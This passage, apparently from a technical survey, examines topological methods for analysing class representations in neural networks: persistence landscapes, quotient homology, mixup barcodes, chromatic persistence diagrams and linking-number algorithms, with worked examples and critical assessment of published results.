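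The other three tasks were detecting pulsars from radio signals, forged banknotes from image statistics, and faults in electric motors from current measurements. In all three, the topology simplified with depth, and did so faster with ReLU than with tanh. On the banknotes, loops and voids disappeared with both activations, but the tanh network left the class of genuine notes in two connected components. That barcode was computed from a test set of only 240 notes, from which the experimenters had first removed outliers.

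In *Activation Landscapes as a Topological Summary of Neural Network Performance*, Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik (2021) avoid choosing a scale by condensing each barcode into one number. They rescale each layer's cloud so that its two farthest points are 1 apart. They then draw a tent over each bar that rises from zero at the birth to half the bar's length at the midpoint, then returns to zero at the death. Sorting the tents' heights at every scale gives a sequence of curves called a persistence landscape. They measure complexity by the landscape's norm, which is the square root of the total area under the squared curves.

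A bar of length L adds L³/12 to the squared norm, so the norm depends far more on the bars' length than on their number. Nine loops with bars of length 0.1 together add 0.00075, while one loop with a bar of length 0.3 adds 0.00225.

Wheeler and colleagues trained 100 ReLU networks on the nine-disc data and followed the loops of the surrounding class. Complexity did not fall steadily with depth, and it departed further from a steady fall as the networks became more accurate. They present this as contradicting the earlier study. It does contradict a decrease at every layer, but the number of holes can fall while the norm rises, for example if a layer closes eight of the nine holes and widens the ninth relative to the whole cloud.

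Their second experiment, on handwritten digits, pooled all ten classes and treated every point beyond the median distance from the centre as a single point. In the last layers of a trained network, each digit's points lay roughly along their own ray from the origin. The ten rays meet at the centre and again at the single outer point, forming nine loops. Higher "complexity" here would reflect well-separated classes.

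### Separating topology from geometry

A barcode can also contain a long bar when the shape has no hole. Suppose we bend a line segment into a circle of radius 1 but leave a gap of 0.1 between its ends. The segment still has no loop, but its barcode has a bar from about 0.1 to 1.73, because the ends are close together.

*A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2025) avoids this error by finding which inputs a ReLU network maps to exactly the same point. It then glues those inputs together in the input space and measures the topology of the result there. Merging points is the only way the network can change the topology of a closed and bounded data set, because a network that merges no two points of the set is a homeomorphism on it.

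1. Divide the input space into regions. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input, and the inputs with the same on–off pattern in every layer so far form a convex region with flat sides. Within one region the network only multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector.
2. Look for merges between regions. For a data point p in one region, a linear program (a standard routine for solving systems of linear inequalities) determines whether a second region contains any x with the same output. The unknown x has to satisfy the second region's inequalities, A₂x ≤ b₂, and the equation Φ₂(x) = Φ₁(p), where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the two regions' maps.
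3. Collect the merged points into groups. If p merges with q and q with r, all three belong together.
4. Start from the distances between the inputs and set the distance between any two points in the same group to 0. Then recompute every other distance as the shortest path that may use these free jumps.
5. Compute persistent homology from the new distances.

Beshkov illustrates this with a small network whose inputs are the corners of a unit square. Opposite corners share a label, so no line separates the two classes. The network's second layer sends (0,0) and (1,1) to the same point and leaves the other two corners apart. Step 4 changes the distance between the merged corners from 1.41 to 0, which reduces the four pieces to three. A line can separate the classes in the new representation.

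A network can also merge points within one region by flattening it. Beshkov proves that one can ignore such merges if the part of the data's underlying shape inside each region is convex. This condition becomes more plausible as networks grow and the regions shrink.

Beshkov tested the method by training 30 ReLU networks on each of the three synthetic data sets, using fewer points than the original study. Ordinary persistent homology reproduced the fast fall in Betti numbers, but quotient homology showed a slower fall on all three data sets. On this interpretation, the early layers twist the classes until their barcodes look simpler, and the actual merging happens later. Flattened regions were very rare, which suggests that these networks seldom collapsed whole regions to a point, the mechanism that Naitzat and colleagues describe.

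In another experiment, on concentric spheres, the network that Beshkov plots merged points only in its last layer. The layer widths may explain this, since two flat pieces of dimension 4 or less usually don't intersect in the 25-unit hidden layers but can easily overlap in the two-unit output layer.

The method examines only regions that contain data points, so it can miss merges with other regions and count too many pieces, which could explain some of the slower fall. It can also report a false merge when the point x it finds lies in the right region but not on the shape the data came from. The method needs a good estimate of the input's topology, which is rarely available for photographs, and the number of linear programs grows roughly with the square of the sample size.

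It is less clear how much the distinction matters for classification. A linear readout requires each class to be on its own side of a hyperplane, and a class can meet that requirement with all nine pieces and nine loops intact. Beshkov points out, however, that trained classifiers often squeeze each class towards a single point, a phenomenon known as neural collapse.

### Following the pieces alone

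In their tool, HOLE, Athreya and Rosen pool all classes at a layer and track which points join as the scale grows. This is equivalent to single-linkage clustering, an older method that repeatedly joins the two closest clusters. They leave out holes and report that they have not seen loops help interpret a classifier.

Two scores compare the clusters with the labels. Purity is the fraction of points that belong to the most common class in their cluster. Homogeneity is the fraction of points that lie in the cluster with the most points from their class. For 200 images in ten equal classes, putting each image in its own cluster gives purity 1 and homogeneity 0.05, while putting all the images in one cluster gives purity 0.1 and homogeneity 1. HOLE picks the scale that maximises 0.7 times purity plus 0.3 times homogeneity.

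In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, homogeneity stayed below 0.15 up to layer 8, then rose to 0.23, 0.77 and 0.87 at layers 9, 10 and 11. Over the same layers, the number of clusters fell from 181 to 33, and purity stayed at or above 0.95. The jump is real, but the scoring partly explains the low early values. Isolated points already score 0.715, so a layer without compact clusters is almost completely fragmented, however its classes are arranged. A linear probe might well succeed at layer 9, since a hyperplane can separate classes that do not form compact clusters.

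The same scores show how damaged images affect the last layer. Under the strongest random noise, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 68.3% and the number of clusters rose from 33 to 128. The largest cluster of each class held on average 37% of the class's points, down from 87%. Purity stayed at 0.95, so the classes had broken into fragments with little mixing. Athreya and Rosen suggest using this fragmentation as a sign of damage that does not depend on measuring accuracy. Fragmentation follows accuracy only loosely, however. Heavy fog and heavy motion blur left almost the same share in the largest cluster (53% and 52%), although accuracy was 75.8% under fog and 81.8% under blur. Measuring fragmentation this way also requires labels, as measuring accuracy does.

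To compress the transformer, they stored its weights as 8-bit integers. Accuracy fell by two percentage points, or four images out of 200, and homogeneity fell by 0.10 at layer 10 (from 0.71) and by 0.05 at layer 11 (from 0.85). They conclude that accuracy understates the damage. The drop of 0.10 is weak evidence for this, because homogeneity at layer 10 also differed by 0.06 (0.77 versus 0.71) between their two sets of measurements on the uncompressed network, each averaged over three samples of images.

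### Linked and unlinked classes give the same numbers

Sliding interlocked tori apart does not change either class's Betti numbers or barcode, as the first section showed. The landscape norm is computed from the barcode, so it does not change either. Quotient homology would also give (9,9,0) for each class at the input, whether the tori are interlocked or separated, because nothing has merged yet.

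If a class's Betti numbers fall to (1,0,0) in a later layer of width 3, no closed curve in that class can have a nonzero linking number with one in the other class. Any such curve bounds a surface inside its own class, and the other class cannot cross that surface without the two classes overlapping. But in layers where the loops survive, the Betti numbers are the same whether or not the network has already unlinked the loops.

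Pooling the classes and tracking only connected components does not show whether a plane can separate them. The two thick rings from the first section are 0.4 apart when interlocked. If we slide the upright ring two units to the right instead of five, the rings lie side by side, also 0.4 apart at their closest. With dense samples, both arrangements form two clusters that merge at a scale of about 0.4, and just below that scale purity and homogeneity are both 1. Yet of these two arrangements, only the side-by-side one has a separating plane, such as x = 1.5.

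## Measuring how one class surrounds or overlaps another

We can see how two classes are placed relative to each other by computing the barcode of one class and checking how it changes when the other is added. If airplane points fill a hole in the cloud of bird points, adding them makes the hole close sooner. Wagner and colleagues turned this idea into the mixup barcode, which records how much sooner each hole closes.

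Image persistence, which Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner, Harer and Morozov introduced in 2009, follows only the holes of the first class. The barcode of the pooled classes would not be enough, because it mixes the birds' holes with the airplanes' holes and with holes that form only when the classes are combined.

### The mixup barcode

Given two classes A and B, we build two Vietoris–Rips complexes at each scale r, one from A alone and one from A and B together. The larger complex contains every loop in the smaller one, but triangles with corners in B may fill some of these loops. Image persistence tracks which holes of A are still open in the larger complex.

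Each hole of A then has three numbers (b, d′, d).

- The birth b is the scale at which the hole appears in A's complex.
- The early death d′ is the scale at which the hole closes, or merges with an older hole of A, in the larger complex.
- The death d is the scale at which the same happens in A's complex alone.

The early death d′ can't come after d, because anything that fills a hole in A's complex is also in the larger complex. The hole's mixup is d − d′, and its mixup percentage is (d − d′)/(d − b), the fraction of the bar that B removes. The total mixup is the sum of the mixups of all the bars. The percentages can also be added or averaged.

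For example, let A be the four corners (±1, ±1, 0) of a square in three-dimensional space. Its loop lasts from 2 to 2.83. A single point of B fills the loop as soon as it is joined to all four corners, because it then forms a filled triangle with each side. The early death is therefore the distance from the point to the farthest corner, but never less than 2 or more than 2.83.

| Point of B | Distance to farthest corner | (b, d′, d) | Mixup | Mixup percentage |
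|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0), the centre | 1.41 | (2, 2, 2.83) | 0.83 | 100% |
| (0, 0, 2), above the centre | 2.45 | (2, 2.45, 2.83) | 0.38 | 46% |
| (0, 0, 10), far away | 10.10 | (2, 2.83, 2.83) | 0 | 0% |

A linear readout can still succeed when the mixup is 100%. The point (0, 0, 1.4) is within 2 of every corner, so it also gives 100%, but the plane z = 0.7 separates it from the square.

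The mixup percentage also depends on how densely A is sampled. Suppose A is a fine sample of the circle through the four corners, which has radius 1.41. Its loop then lasts from nearly 0 to 2.45, and adding a point at the centre closes it at 1.41 instead. The mixup percentage is 42% rather than 100%, although the underlying shapes are the same.

### What each degree measures

In degree 0 the bars represent pieces of A, and mixup measures how much sooner the pieces join when they can connect through B. If two points of A are 4 apart and a point of B lies halfway between them, the two points of A join at scale 2 instead of 4, so the mixup is 50%. This can happen because the classes overlap, or because B lies in a gap between two parts of A.

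In degree 1, mixup measures how much sooner A's loops fill in when B is added. In degree 2, it does the same for enclosed voids. A high degree-2 value in three-dimensional space therefore means that A surrounds part of B. A class that completely surrounds another in a layer of width n has a hole of degree n − 1. For example, the surrounding class could form a ring in the plane (degree 1) or a hollow sphere in three dimensions (degree 2). Wagner and colleagues describe interactions in degrees between 0 and n − 1 as subtler and harder to name.

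In a layer of width 512, one class literally surrounding another would appear in degree 511, which is far beyond what anyone can compute. Only degrees 0 and 1, and sometimes 2, are feasible. In wide layers, these detect overlap and filled loops, but not whether one class encloses another.

### Computing it with two matrices

Persistent homology programs store a complex as a boundary matrix. Each simplex (a point, edge, triangle and so on) has a row and a column, ordered by when the simplices appear. A triangle's column has a 1 in the rows of its three edges, and an edge's column has a 1 in the rows of its two endpoints. The arithmetic is modulo 2, so an edge that occurs twice in a sum cancels.

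A column's pivot is its lowest 1. To reduce the matrix, the program adds earlier columns to later ones until no two columns have the same pivot. If a triangle's reduced column has an edge as its pivot, that edge created a loop and that triangle filled it in. The mixup barcode algorithm reduces two such matrices.

1. Build the boundary matrix of the complex of A and B together, breaking ties so that simplices enter one at a time.
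2. Move the rows of simplices that lie entirely in A to the top, keeping the order otherwise unchanged.
3. Make a second matrix by copying the first and setting every entry that involves a simplex outside A to zero.
4. Reduce both matrices.
5. Go through the simplices of A that create a hole, which are those whose columns in the second matrix have become zero. For each one, read the birth from its own scale. Then find the column that has it as a pivot in each matrix. The second matrix gives the death and the first gives the early death.

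The second step reveals the early death. Because A's rows are at the top, a column's pivot lies in A only if all the column's remaining nonzero entries do. Such a column describes a filling whose boundary lies entirely in A, though the filling itself may use points of B.

In the example with a point at the centre, each of the four triangles has one side of the square and two spokes as its edges. Every spoke belongs to two triangles, so when the program adds the four columns, the spokes cancel and only the sides of the square remain. The pivot is the side that appeared last, which created the loop. All four triangles are present at scale 2, so the early death is 2.

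In the worst case, the running time grows with the cube of the number of simplices. Finding loops in a cloud of 600 points can involve about 36 million triangles. Computations are much faster in practice, but image persistence was still slow enough that few people used it. In *Efficient Computation of Image Persistence*, Bauer and Schmahl (2022) adapted the shortcuts that had made ordinary persistent homology practical, such as skipping columns that are known to reduce to zero. They released a version of the program Ripser that takes about as long as a basic version of ordinary Ripser. Wagner and colleagues modified this software for their experiments.

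The two matrices share one ordering so that each bar of A can be matched with its shortened version. Two separate barcodes would give the total mixup but not the percentages, which require knowing which shortened bar belongs to which original.

The matching pairs bars by the simplex that created them, so its weakness is that it depends on how the program breaks ties between simplices that appear at the same scale. In degree 0 every point appears at scale 0, so the matching depends on the order in which the points are listed. Suppose A consists of points at 0, 2 and 5 on a line, and B is a point at 3.5. The pieces of A join at scales 2 and 3 without B, and at 1.5 and 2 with B. The mixup percentages are 0% and 50% if the points of A are listed as 0, 2, 5, but 25% and 33% if they are listed as 0, 5, 2. The total mixup is 1.5 in both cases. Shuffling the points and recomputing shows how much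 an average percentage depends on their order.

### Experiments on digits and photographs

Wagner and colleagues first applied the method to raw images, comparing every pair of the ten classes in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and in CIFAR-10. The average mixup percentages in degree 0 were often about ten times as high for CIFAR-10 as for MNIST, and the highest was 0.09, between cars and deer. Among the digits, fours and nines had the most mixup. Many of their bars each shortened slightly, which suggests that the two classes touch along a broad but shallow boundary. The ordinary barcodes did not distinguish the two datasets in this way.

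Whether a value of 0.09 is small depends on what complete mixing would produce. Suppose two classes of equal size, A and B, are completely mixed and fill the same d-dimensional region evenly. Adding B to A doubles the density of points, which multiplies the typical gap between them by about 2^(−1/d). The gap shrinks by 29% in two dimensions, 7% in ten and 3% in twenty. Even complete mixing could therefore produce a mean mixup of only a few percent if the data vary in many directions. Shuffling the labels of the two classes and recomputing the barcode would give a baseline.

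The main experiment followed the classes through a trained perceptron, a network in which every unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer. It had five layers, of widths 512, 256, 128, 10 and 3. One copy learned to distinguish zeros, ones and twos and reached 99% test accuracy. Another learned to distinguish airplanes, cars and birds and reached 76%.

Wagner and colleagues recorded the representations of test images at every layer and at successive stages of training. They took each class in turn as A and the other two together as B, added up the mixup percentages of all the bars, and kept the largest of the three sums. They used all the points in degree 0, but in degree 1 they reduced A to 500 points and B to 100.

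| | Digits (99% accuracy) | Photographs (76% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Over training | Mixup falls quickly | Mixup generally falls but stays much higher |
| Last layer, degree 0 | Low by the end | Falls at first, then settles at a fairly high value |
| Last layer, degree 1 | Low by the end | Stays constant |

Before training, the mixup between digit classes grew from layer to layer. Wagner and colleagues attribute this to the random starting weights, which scramble input classes that were already fairly well separated.

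Removing points from B can lower the total mixup but cannot raise it. A hole's birth and death depend on A alone, while triangles that use points of B can fill the hole early. Removing points can only remove such triangles, not add them, so the early death either stays the same or moves later. The 100 points were chosen with k-medoids, a clustering method that represents each cluster by one of its own points.

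However, their argument does not cover A. Thinning the fine circle to the four corners of the square raised the mixup percentage from 42% to 100%. A sample of 500 points from A could therefore have more or less mixup than the full class.

### Does entanglement hinder training?

Olah conjectured in the 2014 essay that tangled classes make a network harder to train. Wagner and colleagues interpret their results as support for this, because mixup stayed high on the data set that was difficult for the network. The support is weak, and they describe the experiments as preliminary.

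The comparison involves only two data sets, which differ in many other ways. The photographs have colour, varied backgrounds and 3,072 input coordinates, compared with 784 for the digits. Any measurement that differs between the two sets would also appear to correlate with training difficulty.

High mixup in the last layer could also be a consequence of classification errors rather than their cause. The second network misclassifies 24% of its test images, so in its last layer many points of one class lie among the points of another. Pieces of the first class can then join through the second, which raises the mixup in degree 0.

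Adding up the percentages has a further problem in degree 1, which averaging them would avoid. The number of loops varies between layers and data sets, so a class with many small loops can have a higher sum than a class with a few loops, even if B shortens each loop by the same proportion.

A stronger test would train the same architecture on the same data many times and check whether mixup early in training predicts the final accuracy. It should also check whether mixup predicts accuracy better than a linear probe on the same layer.

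Wagner and colleagues give a reason to measure more than accuracy, using two training runs of a small network with three-dimensional representations. Both runs reach nearly 100% test accuracy, but in one, a ring of red points tightens around some blue points instead of moving away from them. New inputs that land near where the ring tightens are likely to be misclassified. The example is synthetic, but unlike the main comparison, it keeps the data and architecture fixed.

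### Six diagrams instead of one

A separate line of work, chromatic topological data analysis, treats class labels as colours and computes several barcodes at once. In *Chromatic Alpha Complexes*, Cultrera di Montesano, Draganov and colleagues (2022) proposed a "6-pack" of persistence diagrams, which contain the same information as barcodes but show each bar as a point whose coordinates are its birth and death. The table lists the six diagrams, with their bars for the square's loop when B is the point at height 2 above the square's centre. The relative bar is in degree 2, and the others are in degree 1.

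| Diagram | What it follows | Bar in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Holes of A alone | 2 to 2.83 |
| Codomain | Holes of A and B together | 2 to 2.45 |
| Image | Holes of A that stay open when B is added | 2 to 2.45 |
| Kernel | Holes of A that B has filled | 2.45 to 2.83 |
| Cokernel | Holes of A and B together that A does not have | None |
| Relative | Holes of A and B together after shrinking A to a single point | 2.45 to 2.83 |

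The relative diagram has a void because the four triangles that meet at B form a tent over the square, and shrinking the square to a point closes the bottom of the tent.

Cultrera di Montesano and colleagues prove that the total length of the domain's bars equals that of the kernel's and image's bars combined, so the total mixup equals the total length of the kernel's bars. The individual bars can differ, as an example in the mixup paper shows. Class A consists of two circles that appear at steps 1 and 2. A tube in A joins them at step 5, and a disc in A fills the remaining loop at step 6. Discs from B fill the second circle at step 3 and the first at step 4. The mixup bars run from 4 to 6 for the first circle and from 3 to 5 for the second, while the kernel's bars run from 3 to 6 and from 4 to 5. Both pairs have a total length of 4, but neither kernel bar measures how much sooner B closed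 a particular circle.

The chromatic approach is most useful with three or more classes. Suppose the birds form a loop, with airplanes filling one half of it and cars the other. A mixup barcode of birds against all other points shows that the loop is filled early, but not that it takes both classes to fill it. Cultrera di Montesano and colleagues distinguish such cases by giving each class a colour and comparing three complexes. Each simplex has corners of only one colour in the first complex, up to two in the second, and up to three in the third. The kernel of the map from the first complex to the second contains loops of one class that a single other class fills. The cokernel of the map from the second to the third contains loops that need all three classes to form. In their test, a blue circle lay over a background that was half green and half orange. A diagram designed for loops that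 two other colours fill together contained one prominent point, as expected.

A 6-pack also has drawbacks. Natarajan, Chaplin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Topology of Multi-species Localization* that the inclusion of one colour into the union treats the two colours differently, which causes trouble when one is much denser than the other. The number of diagrams also rises steeply with the number of colours. Complexes with a limited number of colours address both problems, but their diagrams are hard to interpret and do not show when two colours form a loop in the same place.

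They propose keeping a separate complex for every combination of k colours and mapping them all into the full complex. With k = 1, each class has its own complex, so two classes that form rings in the same place start with two loops. These become one loop in the full complex, which produces a bar in the kernel. They tested the method on 1,485 simulated tumours and on tissue from 43 colorectal tumours, but not on neural networks.

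Most of this software was designed for points in two or three dimensions and uses chromatic versions of the alpha complex, which contains far fewer simplices than the Vietoris–Rips complex in low dimensions. The survey *Chromatic Topological Data Analysis* (Cultrera di Montesano, Draganov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the worst-case size for n randomly coloured points in d dimensions grows as n to the power d/2, with the exponent rounded up. This is n in the plane and n² in three-dimensional space, but n²⁵⁶ in a layer of width 512. Wide layers therefore need Vietoris–Rips complexes, which the mixup experiments used.

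The survey also describes a quicker measure of overlap, the MST-ratio. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest network of edges that connects a set of points. The MST-ratio is the combined length of the two classes' separate trees divided by the length of the tree for all the points. It is near 1 for two well-separated clusters and about 1.41 for points scattered uniformly in a square and coloured at random. It treats both classes alike and does not depend on the order of the points. However, it has the same problem in high dimensions as mixup in degree 0. By the same density argument, complete mixing in d dimensions gives a ratio of about 2 to the power 1/d, which is only 1.07 in ten dimensions.

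### How stable the measurements are

Small errors in the data should not greatly change a useful descriptor. In *Gromov-Hausdorff distance between chromatic metric pairs and stability of the six-pack*, Draganov, Rosenmeier and Zava (2025) prove this for all six diagrams. They match the points of two coloured data sets, respecting the colours, in the way that best preserves distances. The constrained Gromov–Hausdorff distance between the data sets is half the largest change in any pairwise distance under this matching. Each diagram changes by at most twice the Gromov–Hausdorff distance. If the best matching changes no pairwise distance by more than 0.1, the ends of the bars move by at most 0.1, though bars of length 0.2 or less may appear or vanish.

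The theorem applies to Čech complexes, which are closely related to Vietoris–Rips complexes and join a set of points into a simplex when the balls around them share a common point. In *Persistent Homology for Labeled Datasets*, Fu, Lagoda and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem for Vietoris–Rips complexes and use it to derive a stability result for mixup barcodes.

Neither result makes the mixup percentage stable. If a bar runs from 1.00 to 1.01 and B closes it at 1.00, its percentage is 100%, but moving a few points by 0.01 could reduce this to 0% or remove the bar. When Wagner and colleagues add up percentages, a bar like this counts as much as a long one. It would be safer to ignore bars below a minimum length or to report the total mixup as well, after rescaling each layer to a common size.

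The stability theorems also offer little protection against wrong labels, because the matching has to pair points of the same colour. If the point at the centre of the square were an airplane mislabelled as a bird, that one error would raise the loop's mixup from 0% to 100%.

### Surrounding is different from linking

The point at the centre of the square gives the highest possible mixup, but a single point cannot link with a loop in three-dimensional space because it can move up and away without touching the loop.

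Mixup cannot show whether two loops are linked, even when the point is replaced with a closed curve. If B is a densely sampled curve that passes down through the centre of the square and returns outside it, the two loops are linked. If the curve instead turns just below the centre and comes back up inside the square, they are not linked, because the curve's two passages cancel. Both curves include the centre point, so both give the square's loop the triple (2, 2, 2.83), the same as the single point. Wagner and colleagues mention two interlocked rings as an example of what degree 1 captures. These rings do produce mixup, but so do many arrangements that are not linked.

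Linked curves can also have very little mixup. Let A be a finely sampled circle of radius 1, and let B be a ring of radius 0.2 threaded around one part of it. A's loop lasts until scale 1.73 without B and until about 1.61 with it, because B's points are all near one side of A and do little to fill the middle. The mixup is only 7%, although the linking number is 1 or −1. With the roles reversed, the large circle passes through the middle of the small ring and shortens its bar by 42%. Unlike the size of the linking number, mixup depends on which class plays the role of A and on how close the points are.

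## Computing the linking number of two classes

The linking number is defined for closed curves, but a trained network produces separate points. Calculating the linking number of two given curves is simple, so most of the difficulty is in finding suitable curves in the two classes' point clouds.

### Three equivalent definitions

Suppose X and Y are closed curves in three-dimensional space that do not touch, and each has a direction.

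The first definition, used for the interlocked tori, counts Y's signed passages through a disc stretched across X. Edelsbrunner and Zomorodian (2003), in *Computing Linking Numbers of a Filtration*, explain that any surface with X as its edge gives the same total, provided it has two sides. A Möbius strip has only one side, so counting passages through it determines only whether the linking number is odd or even.

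The second definition uses a flat picture of the curves from some direction. Wherever one curve passes over the other, we imagine turning the upper strand 90 degrees counter-clockwise. The crossing counts as 1 if the turned strand points roughly the same way as the lower strand, and as −1 otherwise. The linking number is half the sum over all crossings between X and Y. Different views can have different numbers of crossings, but they all give the same linking number.

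The third definition is the Gauss integral:

link(X, Y) = (1/4π) ∮∮ (x − y) · (dx × dy) / |x − y|³

For each point x on X and y on Y, the direction from y to x is a point on the unit sphere. The integral adds up the area this point sweeps as x and y move along their curves, with a sign for orientation, and divides by 4π, the area of the whole sphere. The result is always a whole number if both curves are closed, but generally not if they are open, as *A Proof of the Invariant Based Formula for the Linking Number* (2020) notes. A fractional value can therefore mean that a loop has not been closed.

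The integral agrees with the crossing count because the direction from y to x matches the viewing direction exactly where X passes over Y. The signed number of times this direction covers the sphere is therefore the signed number of crossings with X on top. The crossings with Y on top have the same signed total, so the second definition halves the sum.

### The Hopf link by hand

Two circles linked once form the Hopf link. Let X(t) = (cos t, sin t, 0) be the unit circle in the plane z = 0, and let Y(s) = (1 + cos s, 0, sin s). These are the core circles of the interlocked tori.

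As the first section showed, Y passes through the flat disc inside X once, at the origin. By the formulas, Y moves downward there (s = π), and X runs counter-clockwise as seen from above. The right-hand rule then makes up the positive direction, so the passage counts as −1.

From straight above, Y looks like a line segment traced twice, so we need a tilted view to count crossings. We draw the point (x, y, z) at (x, y + z/2). X is still the unit circle, and Y becomes an ellipse centred at (1, 0), 2 wide and 1 high. The two cross at about (0.87, 0.50), where Y is on top, and at (0.87, −0.50), where X is on top. Both crossings have sign −1, so half the sum is −1. Only one crossing has X on top, so the Gauss integral is also −1.

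If we shift Y by 3 along the x-axis, the ellipse no longer touches the circle in the tilted view, and all three definitions give 0.

### Other widths

The Gauss integral's use of directions on a sphere extends to shapes of other dimensions. Let M and N be closed shapes of dimensions p and q in a layer of width d. The direction from a point of N to a point of M lies on the unit sphere in d-dimensional space, which has dimension d − 1. The pair of points has p + q independent coordinates.

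If p + q = d − 1, a typical direction comes from a finite number of pairs of points, and the signed count of these pairs is the same for almost every direction. This count defines the linking number in general. It is the degree of the Gauss map, which sends each pair of points to the direction between them. If p + q is smaller, a typical direction comes from no pair. If p + q is larger, the pairs that give a direction typically form a continuous family, so they can't be counted. This is why p + q + 1 must equal the width.

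Ren and Lim use an example in width 5 that one can also check by hand. It has two spherical surfaces of radius √2, about 1.41. The first lies in coordinates 1 to 3, with its centre at −1 on the third axis. The second lies in coordinates 3 to 5, with its centre at 1 on the same axis. We fill the first sphere with a solid ball, which covers the third axis from −2.41 to 0.41. The second sphere meets the ball's three-dimensional space only where coordinates 4 and 5 are 0, at −0.41 and 2.41 on the third axis. Only −0.41 lies inside the ball, so the linking number is 1 or −1.

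If each class varies in at most 20 independent ways, its closed pieces have dimension at most 20, and no two of them can have a linking number in a layer wider than 41. In wider layers, one can compute linking numbers only after a projection to 41 or fewer dimensions.

Projecting the wider layer to fewer dimensions does not recover a linking number. Yang proves that if two shapes have a nonzero linking number, any linear map to a lower-dimensional space makes them intersect. Suppose the projected shapes did not intersect. Then we could gradually shrink the discarded coordinates to zero without the shapes touching, so the linking number would stay the same. But all directions from one shape to the other would then lie in a lower-dimensional slice of the sphere, so the linking number would be 0, which contradicts the assumption that it is nonzero.

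Suppose a loop of birds and a loop of airplanes are linked after projection from 512 coordinates to three. The original loops had no linking number, so the link is a property of the projection only, and claims about the network require separate evidence.

### From point clouds to linked loops

With synthetic data, one often knows the curves. One can then pass closely spaced points along each curve through the network, join their representations in order into a polygon at every layer of width 3, and compute the linking number directly. With real data, an algorithm has to find the loops. Ren and Lim's algorithm takes two point clouds, one for each class, and works as follows.

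1. Project both classes together onto their first three principal components. A layer of width 3 does not need this step.
2. Build a graph for each class by joining every point to its k nearest neighbours in the same class, leaving out edges longer than a threshold ε.
3. Choose a spanning forest in each graph, which is a set of edges that keeps each connected piece connected but contains no loops.
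4. Add back each remaining edge separately. Together with the forest, it closes exactly one loop, and these loops form the graph's cycle basis.
5. For every pair of basis cycles, one from each class, approximate the Gauss integral. Cut each edge into a few pieces, evaluate the formula at their midpoints, add up the results and round to the nearest integer.
6. Stop at the first nonzero integer and return the two loops as evidence of linking. If every pair gives 0, report that the classes are not linked.

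A graph with n points, m edges and c connected pieces has n − c edges in its spanning forest, which leaves m − n + c basis cycles. The four-point square has 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 basis cycle.

Checking only the basis cycles is enough because linking numbers are additive. If two loops in one graph share an edge and run along it in opposite directions, the edge's contributions to the Gauss integral cancel, so the combined loop's linking number with any loop in the other graph is the sum of the two loops' linking numbers with it. Every loop in a graph is a combination of basis cycles. Therefore, if every pair of basis cycles, one from each graph, has linking number 0, so does every other pair of loops, one from each graph.

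The number of linked basis pairs depends on the choice of forest, so it has no such meaning. For example, suppose a frame has two windows side by side and a ring around the bar between them. The ring passes through one window and returns through the other. If the basis consists of the two windows, there are two linked pairs. If it consists of one window and the outer frame, there is only one, because the ring's two passages through the frame cancel. Edelsbrunner and Zomorodian likewise show a graph whose total linking number is 2 or 1 depending on the basis. To compare layers, one could put the linking numbers of all basis pairs in a matrix and use its rank, which does not depend on the basis.

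### Settings and cost

| Setting | Ren and Lim's typical choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, k | 6 to 15 | More neighbours reveal more cycles but take longer |
| Length threshold, ε | 70th percentile of nearest-neighbour distances | Removes long edges that could jump across a gap |
| Pieces per edge | 4 or 8 | More pieces make the integral more accurate |
| Minimum cycle length | 4 edges | Removes triangles, which they consider artefacts of the graph |

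The 70th percentile of nearest-neighbour distance may be too low a threshold. If this distance is measured from each point to its closest neighbour, and the points lie at random along a thin ring, the threshold is about 0.6 times the average gap between consecutive points. About 55% of the gaps are longer than that, so the graph breaks into pieces and the loop disappears. Running the algorithm on two synthetic linked rings with the same sampling density as the real data would be a useful check.

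Raising the threshold ε only adds edges, so a linked pair of loops found at one threshold remains at every higher one. A claim that two classes link at some threshold is therefore weak unless it gives the threshold and compares it with the distance between the classes.

Ren and Lim report a running time of tens of seconds per pair of classes, for about 10,000 points, 100 basis cycles per class and 20 edges per cycle. With four pieces per edge, this means evaluating the formula about 64 million times. Denser graphs would take much longer. If 10,000 points have ten neighbours each on average, the graph has 50,000 edges and at least 40,001 basis cycles, and two such classes have 1.6 billion pairs of cycles.

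Many of these pairs need no integral. When Edelsbrunner and Zomorodian looked for links in molecules, they put a box around each set of loops and skipped pairs whose boxes did not overlap, since a plane then separates the two sets of loops. In a model of a zeolite crystal, this reduced the number of pairs from 169,594 to 308.

### Overlapping classes can look linked

A graph can contain loops where the underlying shape has no holes. For example, a solid cube has no holes, but if we sample it with a 10 × 10 × 10 grid of points and join each point to its nearest neighbors, the graph has 2,700 edges and 1,701 basis cycles.

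These loops can produce false links. Let one class be this grid, and let the other be a copy shifted by half a step in all three directions. The classes fill almost the same cube, so they overlap. Each interior edge of the second grid passes through the centre of a square in the first. For example, the square in the first grid with corners (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) is linked with the square in the second grid with corners (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5, 0.5), because the second square crosses the plane x = 1 once inside the first square and once outside it. The algorithm would report that the classes are linked, although the two solid cubes intersect and therefore have no linking number.

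Longer loops are more likely to link by chance. Flapan and Kozai (2015), in *Linking number and writhe in random linear embeddings of graphs*, study polygons whose corners are random points in a cube. The mean squared linking number of two such polygons is proportional to the product of their numbers of corners. They also cite a proof by Arsuaga and colleagues that the probability of a random polygon linking with any given simple closed curve in the cube approaches 1 as the number of corners grows. Loops in a neighbour graph have short edges and wander less than these polygons, so they probably link less often. But keeping only long loops, as Ren and Lim did for photographs, selects the ones most likely to link by chance.

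A correctly computed nonzero value still shows that no plane separates the sampled points, since otherwise each graph would lie entirely on its own side of the plane and the linking number would be zero. However, trying to separate the same points with a linear classifier would show this with less computation. The linking number adds information only if it can distinguish linked classes from overlapping ones, and the algorithm does not check for overlap.

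### Discarding short loops can hide a link

The guarantee for basis pairs holds only if the algorithm checks all of them. Removing the short cycles also removes any long loop that is a combination of short ones.

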